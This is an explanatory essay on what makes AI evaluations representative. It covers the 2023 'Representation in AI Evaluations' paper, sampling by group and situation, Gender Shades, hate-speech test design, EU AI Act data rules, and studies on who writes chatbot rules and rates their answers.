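# "Representation in AI Evaluations" (2023) and who gets to design AI evaluations

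## The 2023 paper and what it means for an AI test to be representative

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. It consists of test material (such as photographs, questions, recordings or tasks), a way to score the system's responses, and a use for the score, such as deciding whether to release a product. Developers keep the test material separate from the training data because a system trained on the test material will look better than it is. Evaluations include benchmarks, which are fixed tests that let researchers compare many systems, and audits, which check a particular product for faults.

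An evaluation involves people in three roles. The people whose likenesses, words or circumstances appear in the test material are its data subjects. Raters judge the system's answers, or label the material beforehand with the answers that count as correct. Designers decide what to test, which material to collect and what score is good enough. These are usually different people, and the data subjects are often not the system's users. When a hospital tests software that screens X-rays, the users are doctors and the data subjects are patients, who suffer most of the harm if the test misses something.

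In *Representation in AI Evaluations* (2023), Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues asked what would make an AI test representative. Seven of the nine authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which builds the kind of system being tested. The other two were at the University of Washington and the University of Chicago. The group presented the paper in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They use "evaluation" for both benchmarks and audits because the line between the two is unclear.

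"Representation in AI Evaluations" starts from the idea that any claim of representativeness raises two questions: representative of what, and of whom? In one example, a developer plans to release a system that reads street signs in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. Here the "what" is the range of sign types and their meanings, and the "whom" is the four countries. The system could score very well on a test made only of American signs, but the developer still wouldn't know how well it works in the United Kingdom, where signs follow a different standard. The developer might reasonably expect good results in Japan and Indonesia, whose signs resemble the American ones, but the test would not have demonstrated them. Countries count as "groups" here because the paper defines a group as an attribute of the data that is closely tied to a set of people. A national style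 of road sign fits this definition, as does a national variety of a language.

The paper is narrower than its title. Its main proposal, subject-domain representation, is that test data should cover the variety of situations that arise for each chosen group. It discusses training data and the work of raters in a few paragraphs, as topics for future research. On design, Bergman and colleagues recommend that developers consult the people a system will affect, and they describe this as the minimum for good practice. They name a further goal, giving those people control over the data and the system, but don't work out how to reach it.

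The argument's limits follow from the kind of value it rests on. Representation has instrumental value when a more varied test exposes more of a system's faults. It has intrinsic value if people have a claim to be included whatever the results. A developer who could show that a group's data never reveals a new fault would have no instrumental reason to collect it, but leaving the group out could still wrong its members if representation has intrinsic value. Bergman and colleagues accept that representation has both kinds of value, but they build their method on the instrumental kind and say that this leaves work on the intrinsic kind unfinished.

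### The meanings of "representative"

The word "representative" was ambiguous long before anyone applied it to AI. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced its history and found that it can mean typical, proportionate to a population, accurate, or inclusive of everyone relevant. They concluded that the word "can rarely stand alone" because a speaker has to add what a thing is representative of and in what respect.

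The oldest technical idea of a representative sample in statistics is the miniature. In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that governments could survey part of a population and treat it as a small copy of the whole. Some of his colleagues thought this was dangerous because it replaced observation with calculation. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method instead of the sample. He argued that a sample could be out of proportion and still come from a representative method, provided the statistician knew each unit's chance of selection and could correct for it. His argument opened the way for wide use of stratified sampling, in which the statistician divides the population into groups and draws a set number from each. The term is still ambiguous. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) quote the OECD's definition of a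 representative sample, which includes an acknowledgment that the term causes confusion. One of the senses listed there refers only to how the sample was selected, not to what it looks like.

In politics, a representative acts for others. Members of a parliament may not resemble their voters, but they can speak and vote on their behalf, and voters can usually remove them. Chasalow and Levy use the history of American crop reporting to show the difference between acting for a group and resembling it. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to choose a man of sound judgement to report on the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters spoke for their neighbours, who valued them for being better informed than the average farmer. By the 1920s their figures were proving unreliable, partly because neighbours misled them, and the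 department began asking farmers to report only on their own farms. Eventually it turned to random sampling. The sample now resembled the farming population, but the department had lost its long relationship with its volunteers, and the new figures served government planners more than farmers.

A test set for an AI system can likewise match a population closely even though nobody in that population had a say in its questions.

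Even in the statistical sense, two test sets can both be "representative" and have quite different contents. If the word means proportionate, a small group gets a small share of the test, which may then include too few people from that group to support any conclusions about them. Some researchers therefore use "representative" to mean equal numbers from every group, regardless of size.

### How a test set can hide a fault

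The best-known demonstration comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing benchmarks. The makers of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, intended it to be geographically diverse, but nearly 80% of the people in it were lighter-skinned. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of its 500 subjects (22 people) and 7.4% of those in the other benchmark, Adience.

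The two researchers built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had a high share of women and their populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers treated the three lightest as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set. Tests in April and May 2017 produced the following error rates.

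| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer would normally see only the last column, which gives little hint of the first. The last column also depends on the mix of people in the test set. Suppose IBM's product kept the same error rate for each group but were tested on a set with IJB-A's composition. Its overall error would fall from 12.1% to about 5% without any improvement in the product, because lighter-skinned men, on whom it almost never erred, make up 59.4% of that benchmark. The 5% figure is calculated, not measured, and the photographs in IJB-A are less uniform than official portraits, which would also affect the errors.

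Lower-quality photographs in the African portraits cannot explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African subset, where the images were sharp and consistent and the range of skin types was the widest. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru could not determine what else caused the gap, because the companies disclosed little about their training data, and darker skin may go together with facial features or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data.

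The study's error rates describe products from 2017. According to Bergman and colleagues, a follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found smaller gaps between groups in the products that the study had named, which is a very direct example of the instrumental value of representation. The parliamentarians in the dataset did not have to do anything, because their portraits were already public and including them was enough to expose the fault. The project itself, however, grew out of a master's thesis that Buolamwini began after her own struggles with face detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. One case proves little, but it suggests that who designs a test can affect which faults anyone thinks to look for.

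### Two terms that the paper swaps

Bergman and colleagues appear to have confused representational harm with representation bias. They define "representational harm" as what happens when a sample under-represents part of a population and the system then performs badly for that part. They take this from Harini Suresh and John Guttag, but in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag give almost exactly that definition for "representation bias". For them, a representational harm occurs when a system diminishes a particular identity, as when a search engine disproportionately shows advertisements about criminal records to people who search for African American names. A survey by Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022) also uses "representation bias" for under-representation in training data. The confusion doesn't affect the paper's argument,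 but it is safer to use the usual meanings, in which representation bias is under-sampling and representational harm is demeaning a group or failing to recognise that it exists.

Suresh and Guttag also point out that representation bias can occur even in a proportionate sample. If a group is 5% of the population, such a sample will still contain few of its members, and a system trained on it will be less reliable for them. They use a separate term, "evaluation bias", for test data that does not equally represent the parts of the population a system will serve, or for a scoring method that does not suit the system's use.

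Representative data is of limited help when the human judgements attached to it are skewed. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who finds that a smile detector often misses women's smiles and fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring system that marks women down, but it fails because the fault is in the ratings people gave past candidates, and adding more candidates rated the same way only repeats it.

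### What benchmark builders were doing in 2022

To see whether practice had caught up, Bergman and colleagues surveyed the datasets and benchmarks track of the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. They drew 20% of the accepted papers at random and added the winner of the track's best paper award, for a total of 32. Of these, 34% built on or combined existing datasets and 31% collected data from the web. Both methods are cheap ways to get a lot of material, but they tend to reproduce the source's existing majority. Text from the web, for instance, comes disproportionately from wealthier people with internet access.

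More papers claimed representation or diversity than took steps to achieve it. Of the 32 papers in the sample, 12.5% claimed some kind of representation and 25% claimed diversity. According to the main text, three papers (9%) explicitly considered groups when building their data. According to the appendix, only 6% tried to sample by group, which would be two papers. Perhaps one of the three considered groups without sampling by them. The authors do not explain the difference, but it hardly matters in a sample this small.

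A larger weakness is that the survey included papers regardless of subject. The sample includes a benchmark on protein sequences and two on the automated design of neural networks, and it is hard to say which groups of people these benchmarks should cover. The low figure therefore somewhat overstates the neglect. It is still striking that more papers claimed to be representative or diverse than considered groups of people at all.

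### The word in law and standards

Public bodies had started asking for representation by then. Bergman and colleagues' list of such calls includes the 2022 second draft of the AI Risk Management Framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The European Union's AI Act makes representativeness a legal requirement for the data used in "high-risk" systems. Under Article 10, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The Act defines testing data as data used to independently check a system's performance before it goes on the market. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will operate,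 according to a further paragraph reproduced in *Article 10 data and data governance*. This requirement comes close to the question "representative of what, and of whom?", but it applies to the data and gives the people represented in it no say.

The phrase "sufficiently representative" does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, kept the wording but postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed sensitive uses, such as biometrics and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law. One reason the legislators gave was that the technical standards meant to help developers comply were late.

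The same regulation addresses a practical obstacle to representative testing. To check whether a system works equally well for every ethnic group, for example, a tester needs to know people's ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive information. A new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems process such information to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article gives similar permission to organisations that develop or use other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

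## How to build a test set that covers the people and situations a system will meet

The developer of the street-sign reader could largely cover the people and situations it will meet by listing every type of sign in each of the four countries and including an image of each in the test set. If lighting affects recognition and the countries light their signs differently, Bergman and colleagues would also want an image of each type lit the way that country lights it.

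The other example in "Representation in AI Evaluations" is harder. A developer wants to detect hate speech in Portuguese wherever people speak it, including Brazil, Portugal, Angola, Mozambique, and communities in Venezuela, Guyana and the United States. There is no official list of insults, and a word's meaning can vary between countries. "Bicha" means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil, so a detector trained only on Brazilian posts might flag someone in Lisbon for complaining about a queue.

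### What a random sample hides

The easiest way to build a test set for this detector is to collect Portuguese posts at random. Most would come from Brazil, which has by far the most speakers. Suppose that a random sample of 1,000 hateful posts contains 950 from Brazil, 40 from Portugal and 10 from Mozambique, and that the detector misses 5% of the Brazilian posts, 10% of the Portuguese ones and 40% of the Mozambican ones. These numbers are invented. The overall miss rate is

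0.95 × 5% + 0.04 × 10% + 0.01 × 40% = 5.55%.

As with the face analysis products, the overall figure doesn't show the worst result. The overall miss rate could even fall while the detector got worse for Mozambique. If the miss rate there rose from 40% to 80% and the rate for Brazil fell from 5% to 4.5%, the overall rate would drop to just under 5.5%.

A separate score for Mozambique would help, but ten posts are too few to measure it. The standard error of a miss rate is

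√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the miss rate and n is the number of posts. In about 95% of samples, the measured rate falls within roughly two standard errors of the true one. With p = 0.4 and n = 10 the standard error is 0.155, so the Mozambican figure is uncertain by about 30 points either way. (The formula is itself only approximate for such a small sample.) With 400 posts from Mozambique, the standard error falls to 0.024 and the uncertainty to about 5 points.

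Readers of published evaluations can rarely notice either problem. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 195 papers that evaluated models, from leading conferences on language, computer vision and medical imaging. Only 26 reported error bars or a similar measure of uncertainty, and few broke their scores down at all.

Hateful posts are rare in random samples. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label a random sample of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, all posted on 21 September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The Indian sample contained 430 hateful tweets and the Kenyan sample 31. If 0.7% of Portuguese-language posts were hateful and 1% of those came from Mozambique, annotators would have to read nearly six million posts to find 400 such posts.

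Researchers often search for hate speech instead of collecting posts at random. According to *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), Fortuna and colleagues built a Portuguese dataset in 2019 by searching Twitter with 19 keywords, ten hashtags and 29 user profiles, and 31.5% of the 5,668 tweets they kept were hateful. This saves a lot of labour, but people who search by keyword tend to find expressions close to the ones they already know, and they will miss more in countries they know less well.

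### Sampling by group and by situation

Sampling by group, or stratified sampling, fixes the numbers. With 400 hateful posts from each country, for example, every country gets a usable score.

Collecting more posts from a small group does not ensure that the posts are varied. Bergman and colleagues warn that when a group's posts are hard to find, its part of the test set may fill up with duplicates or bland examples. If the 400 Mozambican posts are near-copies of the same ten, the developer has in effect tested only ten posts. The formula would give a margin of 5 points because it assumes that each post is an independent draw, but the real uncertainty would be closer to the original 30.

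Sampling by domain starts instead from the range of situations an evaluation is meant to cover. Bergman and colleagues' model for this is CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are types of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes that should make no difference (such as swapping one city for another), and changes that should shift the answer in a known direction (such as adding an insult to a complaint). Templates then generate many sentences for each cell.

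Ribeiro and colleagues tested software that labels a text as positive or negative. Products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon mislabeled at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Two research models also failed simple negation tests, although they had scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the sentences with negation in a standard benchmark. That benchmark did not include the forms of negation that exposed the fault.

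They also ran a user study in which 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked unaided found 2.2 serious faults each on average. Six others, who had a list of abilities to test, found 5.5. The last six also had templates and wrote about 200 cases per test instead of five, but they found only 6.2, and the difference from 5.5 could easily be chance in groups this small. Knowing what to cover seems to have helped much more than having more cases.

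A test set can cover situations very thoroughly and still leave out whole groups of people. All the CheckList examples are in English, but Ribeiro and colleagues do not say so. Bergman and colleagues criticise this omission, citing a rule named after the linguist Emily Bender that researchers should always name the language they work on. They add that English itself has varieties with different linguistic properties, which the tests would not especially capture.

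There is also a case for keeping some random sampling, though Bergman and colleagues don't make it. HateCheck applies the CheckList idea to hate speech, and its multilingual version includes Portuguese. Tonneau and colleagues ran detectors from 2024 on those tests and on their random tweets. Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, had an average precision of 94.6% on the Portuguese tests and 14.5% on the Portuguese tweets. Average precision is high when a detector ranks hateful posts above all others. Part of the gap arises because this measure falls as hate becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same. But the detectors also often confused hateful tweets with offensive ones, which were 19 times as common in the Portuguese sample. A developer who collected only hateful phrases, however varied, could measure how many the detector misses, but would need a sample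 of ordinary posts to measure how often it flags harmless ones.

### Combining the two

Subject-domain representation applies both methods at once, so the number of examples a group needs depends on how varied its situations are, not on its population. In a hypothetical case from Bergman and colleagues, experts report that people in Portugal have ten times as many distinct hateful words and phrases as Brazilians. The test set might then need ten times as many distinct hateful examples from Portugal, even though Brazil has about twenty times as many people.

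Extra weight cannot replace missing examples. A developer with ten Mozambican posts could count each one forty times, much as pollsters do with underrepresented voters, so that they count as 400 posts in the overall score. But the detector would still have been tested on only ten Mozambican posts, and the margin of error on the Mozambican rate would still be about 30 percentage points. Bergman and colleagues compare this to tokenism, because a few people stand in for everyone like them.

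Some evidence from hate speech detection supports the emphasis on variety. Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hate that existing datasets concentrate on, such as religion, gender or politics, with the targets in their random sample of tweets. Detectors did better in the languages and countries where the targets matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled examples had no significant relationship with performance. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only 12 languages and countries and concerns training data as much as test data.

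Earlier, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) proposed user-representative sampling in *Actionable Auditing*, their follow-up to Gender Shades. They wanted every distinct subgroup of a system's users to be represented equally, whatever its share of the population. Bergman and colleagues focus on data subjects instead of users, and they don't require equal numbers because there may be more to cover in one group than in another.

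Equal numbers are still useful because they give every group's score a similar margin of error. Variety alone does not guarantee this. If Mozambique had only 30 distinct hateful expressions, 30 examples would cover them all, but the miss rate would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. To reduce it, the developer would need more posts that use the same expressions in different ways.

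### Turning group scores into a decision

Once each group has its own score, somebody has to decide how to use the scores, and Bergman and colleagues give no rule for combining them. This table compares Detector A, from the example above, with Detector B, which is also invented. Detector B misses more hate than A in Brazil and less in Mozambique.

| Miss rate | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
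| Brazil | 5% | 8% |
| Portugal | 10% | 10% |
| Mozambique | 40% | 20% |
| Weighted by sample share | 5.55% | 8.2% |
| Equal weight for each country | 18.3% | 12.7% |
| Worst country | 40% | 20% |

A developer who weights by sample share will choose A, and one who uses either of the other rules will choose B. More data would not settle which rule to use, because that is a value judgement about whose exposure to hate should count, and for how much. Weighting by share minimises the total number of missed posts. Weighting countries equally makes one post from Mozambique count as much as 95 from Brazil. Judging by the country with the worst result protects the people the detector serves least well, but ignores any improvement elsewhere.

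Hutchinson and colleagues argue that any single averaged score contains such a judgement, usually unstated, because it assumes that effects on different people can be added up on a common scale. Common measures such as accuracy also weight all errors equally, so the hate-speech detector would be penalised as much for deleting a harmless joke as for leaving a threat online.

The closest Bergman and colleagues come to a rule, in their plans for future research, is that a system should be especially reliable for the communities least able to withstand harm from its errors. For example, hate speech could be particularly dangerous in a Portuguese-speaking country with serious political instability. They suggest collecting more and better examples there, setting stricter limits on errors before release and, if the situation is bad enough, building an evaluation for that country alone.

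### The four steps in practice

Bergman and colleagues divide the practical work into four steps: design, measure, build and monitor. In the design step, which determines most of what follows, the developer states what the system is for, whom it will affect and who has a right to be included, and then works out how each group's situations differ. Technical staff may not be able to do this from their own experience, so the developer should at least consult subject experts and people the system will affect. For the Portuguese detector, this means finding people who know each community's dialects and hateful expressions.

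To measure a dataset, the developer labels its contents by country, topic, length and so on, and compares the result with the design. Researchers have proposed several metrics for dataset diversity but haven't settled how best to measure it. To build the test set, the developer finds new sources or hires people to write examples, and keeps sampling to fill the gaps.

Monitoring continues after release because a test set goes out of date. A full set of Indonesian road signs from 1985 would be little use if the country had since replaced them. Slang changes even faster than road signs. Bergman and colleagues suggest deciding in advance when to recheck the data, such as every six months or whenever someone reports a fault.

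This outline doesn't cover how to turn conversations with affected people into something an evaluator can test. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure in which the evaluator collects people's concerns through interviews, workshops and documents, defines each concern precisely, and links it to something observable. The results go into a "Context Brief", which also records how people are likely to use the system, what is still uncertain and what evidence would help.

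"Representation in AI Evaluations" gives the example of a rail company that wants software to rank job applicants. Asking whether the tool saves staff time or creates more work leads to a measure of productivity, and asking who benefits and who takes on new risks leads to a measure of fairness. The evaluator can answer some questions from the software's outputs alone. Others, such as whether busy recruiters just pick the names at the top of the list, require watching people use it.

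Holmes and colleagues say the process should include people whom the choice of criteria could empower or disadvantage. In the rail example, however, the interviews about the evaluation's purpose are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, not with applicants, who are the data subjects. Holmes and colleagues also allow a language model to stand in when direct consultation is difficult, although they say unwritten knowledge, such as informal workarounds, usually requires talking to people. They describe and illustrate a procedure but do not test whether it exposes more faults.

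### Groups and data that are out of reach

All of this depends on choosing the right groups. Developers often start with age, gender, race, language and location, categories that come largely from censuses and discrimination law. Bergman and colleagues consider this a reasonable start, but warn that the usual categories can work poorly outside the United States, Canada and Europe. In the HateDay samples, for instance, caste-based hatred was specific to India, and a developer using American categories could easily overlook it.

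It is also unclear how finely to divide people. Gender Shades exposed a fault by looking at skin type and gender together, but each further division multiplies the number of examples needed. Three countries, two genders and four age bands make 24 combinations, so at 400 posts each, the Portuguese test set would need 9,600 hateful posts. Many identities also lack sharp boundaries. Bergman and colleagues don't think this problem has a general solution, and ask developers to weigh the trade-offs and revisit their choices as they learn more.

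Some traits, such as sexual orientation and gender identity, may not belong in a dataset because they can be fluid, outsiders often cannot observe them, and recording them can put people at risk. Developers also cannot sample posts from people without internet access, however carefully the design includes them, because those people write none.

Other people have data but do not want to give it up. Anyone who refuses a face scan will usually be missing from the face database, so being represented often means accepting surveillance. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) warns that even a well-intentioned audit of face recognition can harm the people it is meant to protect. Bergman and colleagues leave the decision about whether to be included to the individuals and communities concerned. Some will always refuse, while others may agree if they support the purpose, trust the organisation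 or can set strict conditions. Participants in Casual Conversations, a video dataset for finding fairness problems, consented to appear, were paid and stated their own gender.

Developers can also make participation less risky. A report on demographic data by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit (CDT 2024), lists ways to do this, including combining individual records into totals, keeping data no longer than necessary, and letting people refuse to share their data or ask for its deletion. These methods protect people who take part, but they don't show how well a system works for people who decline.

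When data is missing or people refuse, Bergman and colleagues suggest giving people ownership of their data or a part in the design, and asking whether the technology should exist at all. They also say their framework can help developers report what an evaluation does not cover. If Mozambicans did not want anyone to collect their posts, the developer could disclose that nobody had tested the detector in Mozambique and not release it there, though people there would then go without whatever protection it offers.

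## What changes when different people write the rules and judge the answers

Once the Portuguese test set exists, somebody still has to decide which posts are hateful. Chatbot evaluations depend on the same kind of decision. Raters compare each of the chatbot's answers with a written rule, such as a ban on promoting hatred, and pick a label or a point on a scale. The evaluator then combines the ratings for each answer, often by majority vote, and reports the share of answers that broke the rule.

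A majority vote can erase a minority's view. Suppose that a tenth of the raters belong to the group that an answer insults, that all of them see the insult, and that nobody else does. If the evaluator picks three raters at random, the vote goes against the answer only when at least two of them belong to the group. The chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Adding raters makes the problem worse, because with five, the chance that most of them call the answer hateful falls to 0.9%. An average would still reflect the minority's view, since about 10% of ratings would call the answer hateful. But an answer that annoys a random tenth of raters would get the same average. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator needs separate scores for each group.

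The people who write the rules also affect the score, because raters only judge what the rules ask about.

### Rules from focus groups

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) explored what rules for chatbots would look like if they came from people outside the industry. Three of the six authors, all at Google DeepMind, had also worked on "Representation in AI Evaluations". Between December 2022 and March 2023, the team held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four US communities: women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians.

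The process had four stages. First, experts on hateful speech listed themes for each community, and the researchers had one chatbot provoke another into conversations on those themes. They kept ambiguous conversations and dropped the plainly harmless or very toxic ones. Second, participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. Third, two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, a participant's comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers then merged similar rules, leaving 38. Fourth, outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

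The researchers then sorted these rules into ten categories, along with three sets that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. For each set, this table shows six of the categories as a share of all category labels (a rule can have more than one label).

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
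| Honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

"Humble" covers admitting uncertainty and not making assumptions about the user. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry meant they were "no longer considered underprivileged" and could not get a scholarship. A participant thought it should have admitted it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could.

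Some of the difference probably comes from the method. People who see only ambiguous conversations about identity have little reason to ask for a rule against weapons instructions, like the one in Llama 2's rules. The study also had no comparison group, so other Americans might have asked for the same things. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not propose rules themselves, and that nobody yet knows whether such rules reduce harm better than developers' rules.

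### Raters from the group under attack

A second DeepMind project, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), changed who judges the answers. It studied red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. Each red teamer received instructions that named a rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, whereas public red-teaming events tend to leave the choice of target open.

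Two raters from the targeted group normally judged each of those conversations on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third member of the group, acting as arbitrator, read both explanations and added a rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. They cite "Representation in AI Evaluations" for the idea behind this step, that several views can be legitimate and raters should be able to exchange arguments. In total, 286 people worked as raters or arbitrators.

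To test whether matching raters to the targeted group mattered, the researchers also gave some conversations to raters from outside that group. The table shows how often each set of raters judged that the chatbot had "definitely" or "probably" broken the rule.

| Rule | Raters from the group | Other raters | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | No (p = 0.37) |

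The combined figure for both rules is unreliable. Weidinger and colleagues give the outsiders' combined rate as 39% in a table and 30% in the text, but neither is possible if the rate was 41% for each rule.

Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. People outside the group more often objected when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. Red teamers who targeted their own group were not significantly more successful than others.

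These results show that the choice of raters can change a safety score, but not which score is right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people who experience hate speech know it better and have more right to judge it. The size of the gap is also a little uncertain because the two groups mostly judged different conversations, with only 17% rated by both.

### Which chatbot people prefer

The largest of these studies asked people which chatbot they preferred instead of asking them to identify rule violations. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, which ranks 28 chatbots using the judgements of 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants came from 22 strata defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each person sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, then chose a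 winner or declared a tie on five questions.

A statistical model turns these choices into a ranking. The probability that model A beats model B is

e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν),

where η is A's advantage and ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 0.2 and the models are equally good (η = 0), each wins about 45% of the time and they tie in the remaining 9%. If η rises to 0.2, A wins about 55% and B about 37%. The advantage combines the difference in the models' general appeal with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. To estimate what the whole population would prefer, the researchers weight each group's adjustment by the group's share in the census. A chatbot that only young people like therefore gets no extra credit if the sample contains too many young people.

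Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom.

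Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in score could move one of them several places. Agreement was also high at the top, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best overall.

HUMAINE provides little evidence about safety. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. Most participants were looking for information on subjects such as health, sport or cooking, and probably saw nothing unsafe. The study covers only two countries, and newer models have replaced the ones it ranked. The researchers also work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants and so benefits if evaluators decide they need a more varied group.

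### How much a rater's background explains

Other research suggests that a person's demographic group is a weak predictor of how they will rate, which weakens the case for choosing raters by group. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined three datasets in which many people had rated the same texts. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people rating the same text, or more than 1.7% in the dataset on chatbot safety. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

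Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, reached a similar result by training a language model to predict the ratings of 2,614 people. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education to the model's input barely improved its predictions for people who were not in the training data. For people who were, an ID number helped much more than these traits did. The traits helped mainly when a rater had a unique combination of them, which worked like an ID number.

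A text's wording can determine whether a rater's traits affect their ratings. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found no effect of any rater characteristic by itself in two datasets of harmful language, once it allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others. But in one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. This fits the STAR results, where the clearest gap appeared when raters judged hate speech about their own group.

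A trait can explain very little of the variation in individual ratings and still change a group's score, as STAR's hate-speech result shows. If half the ratings come from each side, the overall rate is 45.5%, and the variance of a yes-or-no rating is 0.455 × 0.545 = 0.248. The 9-point gap between the sides contributes 0.045² = 0.002, or about 0.8% of that variance. But in every 1,000 conversations, raters from one side would report 90 more violations than raters from the other.

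Wang and colleagues explain why both can be true. They treat a rating as the sum of a general baseline, a shift associated with the rater's group, and a personal remainder. Averaging n ratings reduces the variance of the personal part from σ² for a single rating to σ²/n, but the group's shift stays the same size.

Adding one or two people from each group to a panel therefore achieves little, because their ratings will mostly reflect their own personalities. With 100 independent ratings from each side, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 9-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 500 from each side, the standard error is about 3 points. So demographic matching makes most sense when the material concerns a particular group and the evaluator can afford many raters from it.

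### Models in place of raters

Because collecting many ratings is expensive, some researchers and companies propose using language models as raters. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants in research and product development. The promised benefits were faster and cheaper work, more diverse data, and less exposure of people to harmful material. According to one proposal's estimate, a model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on a standard online platform.

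Some of the objections are practical. Models output made-up information, reflect the attitudes of the period their training data came from, and imitate some groups, including older and religious people, less accurately than others. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may solve these problems.

Their other objection, which would apply even to a perfect imitation, is that participation should give people some power over the technology. A human rater can refuse, withdraw, complain, or tell a journalist or regulator about something unethical. If a simulation replaces the rater, the developer keeps all the power over the technology. This argument depends on representation having value in itself, so a developer who only wants to find faults could reject it.

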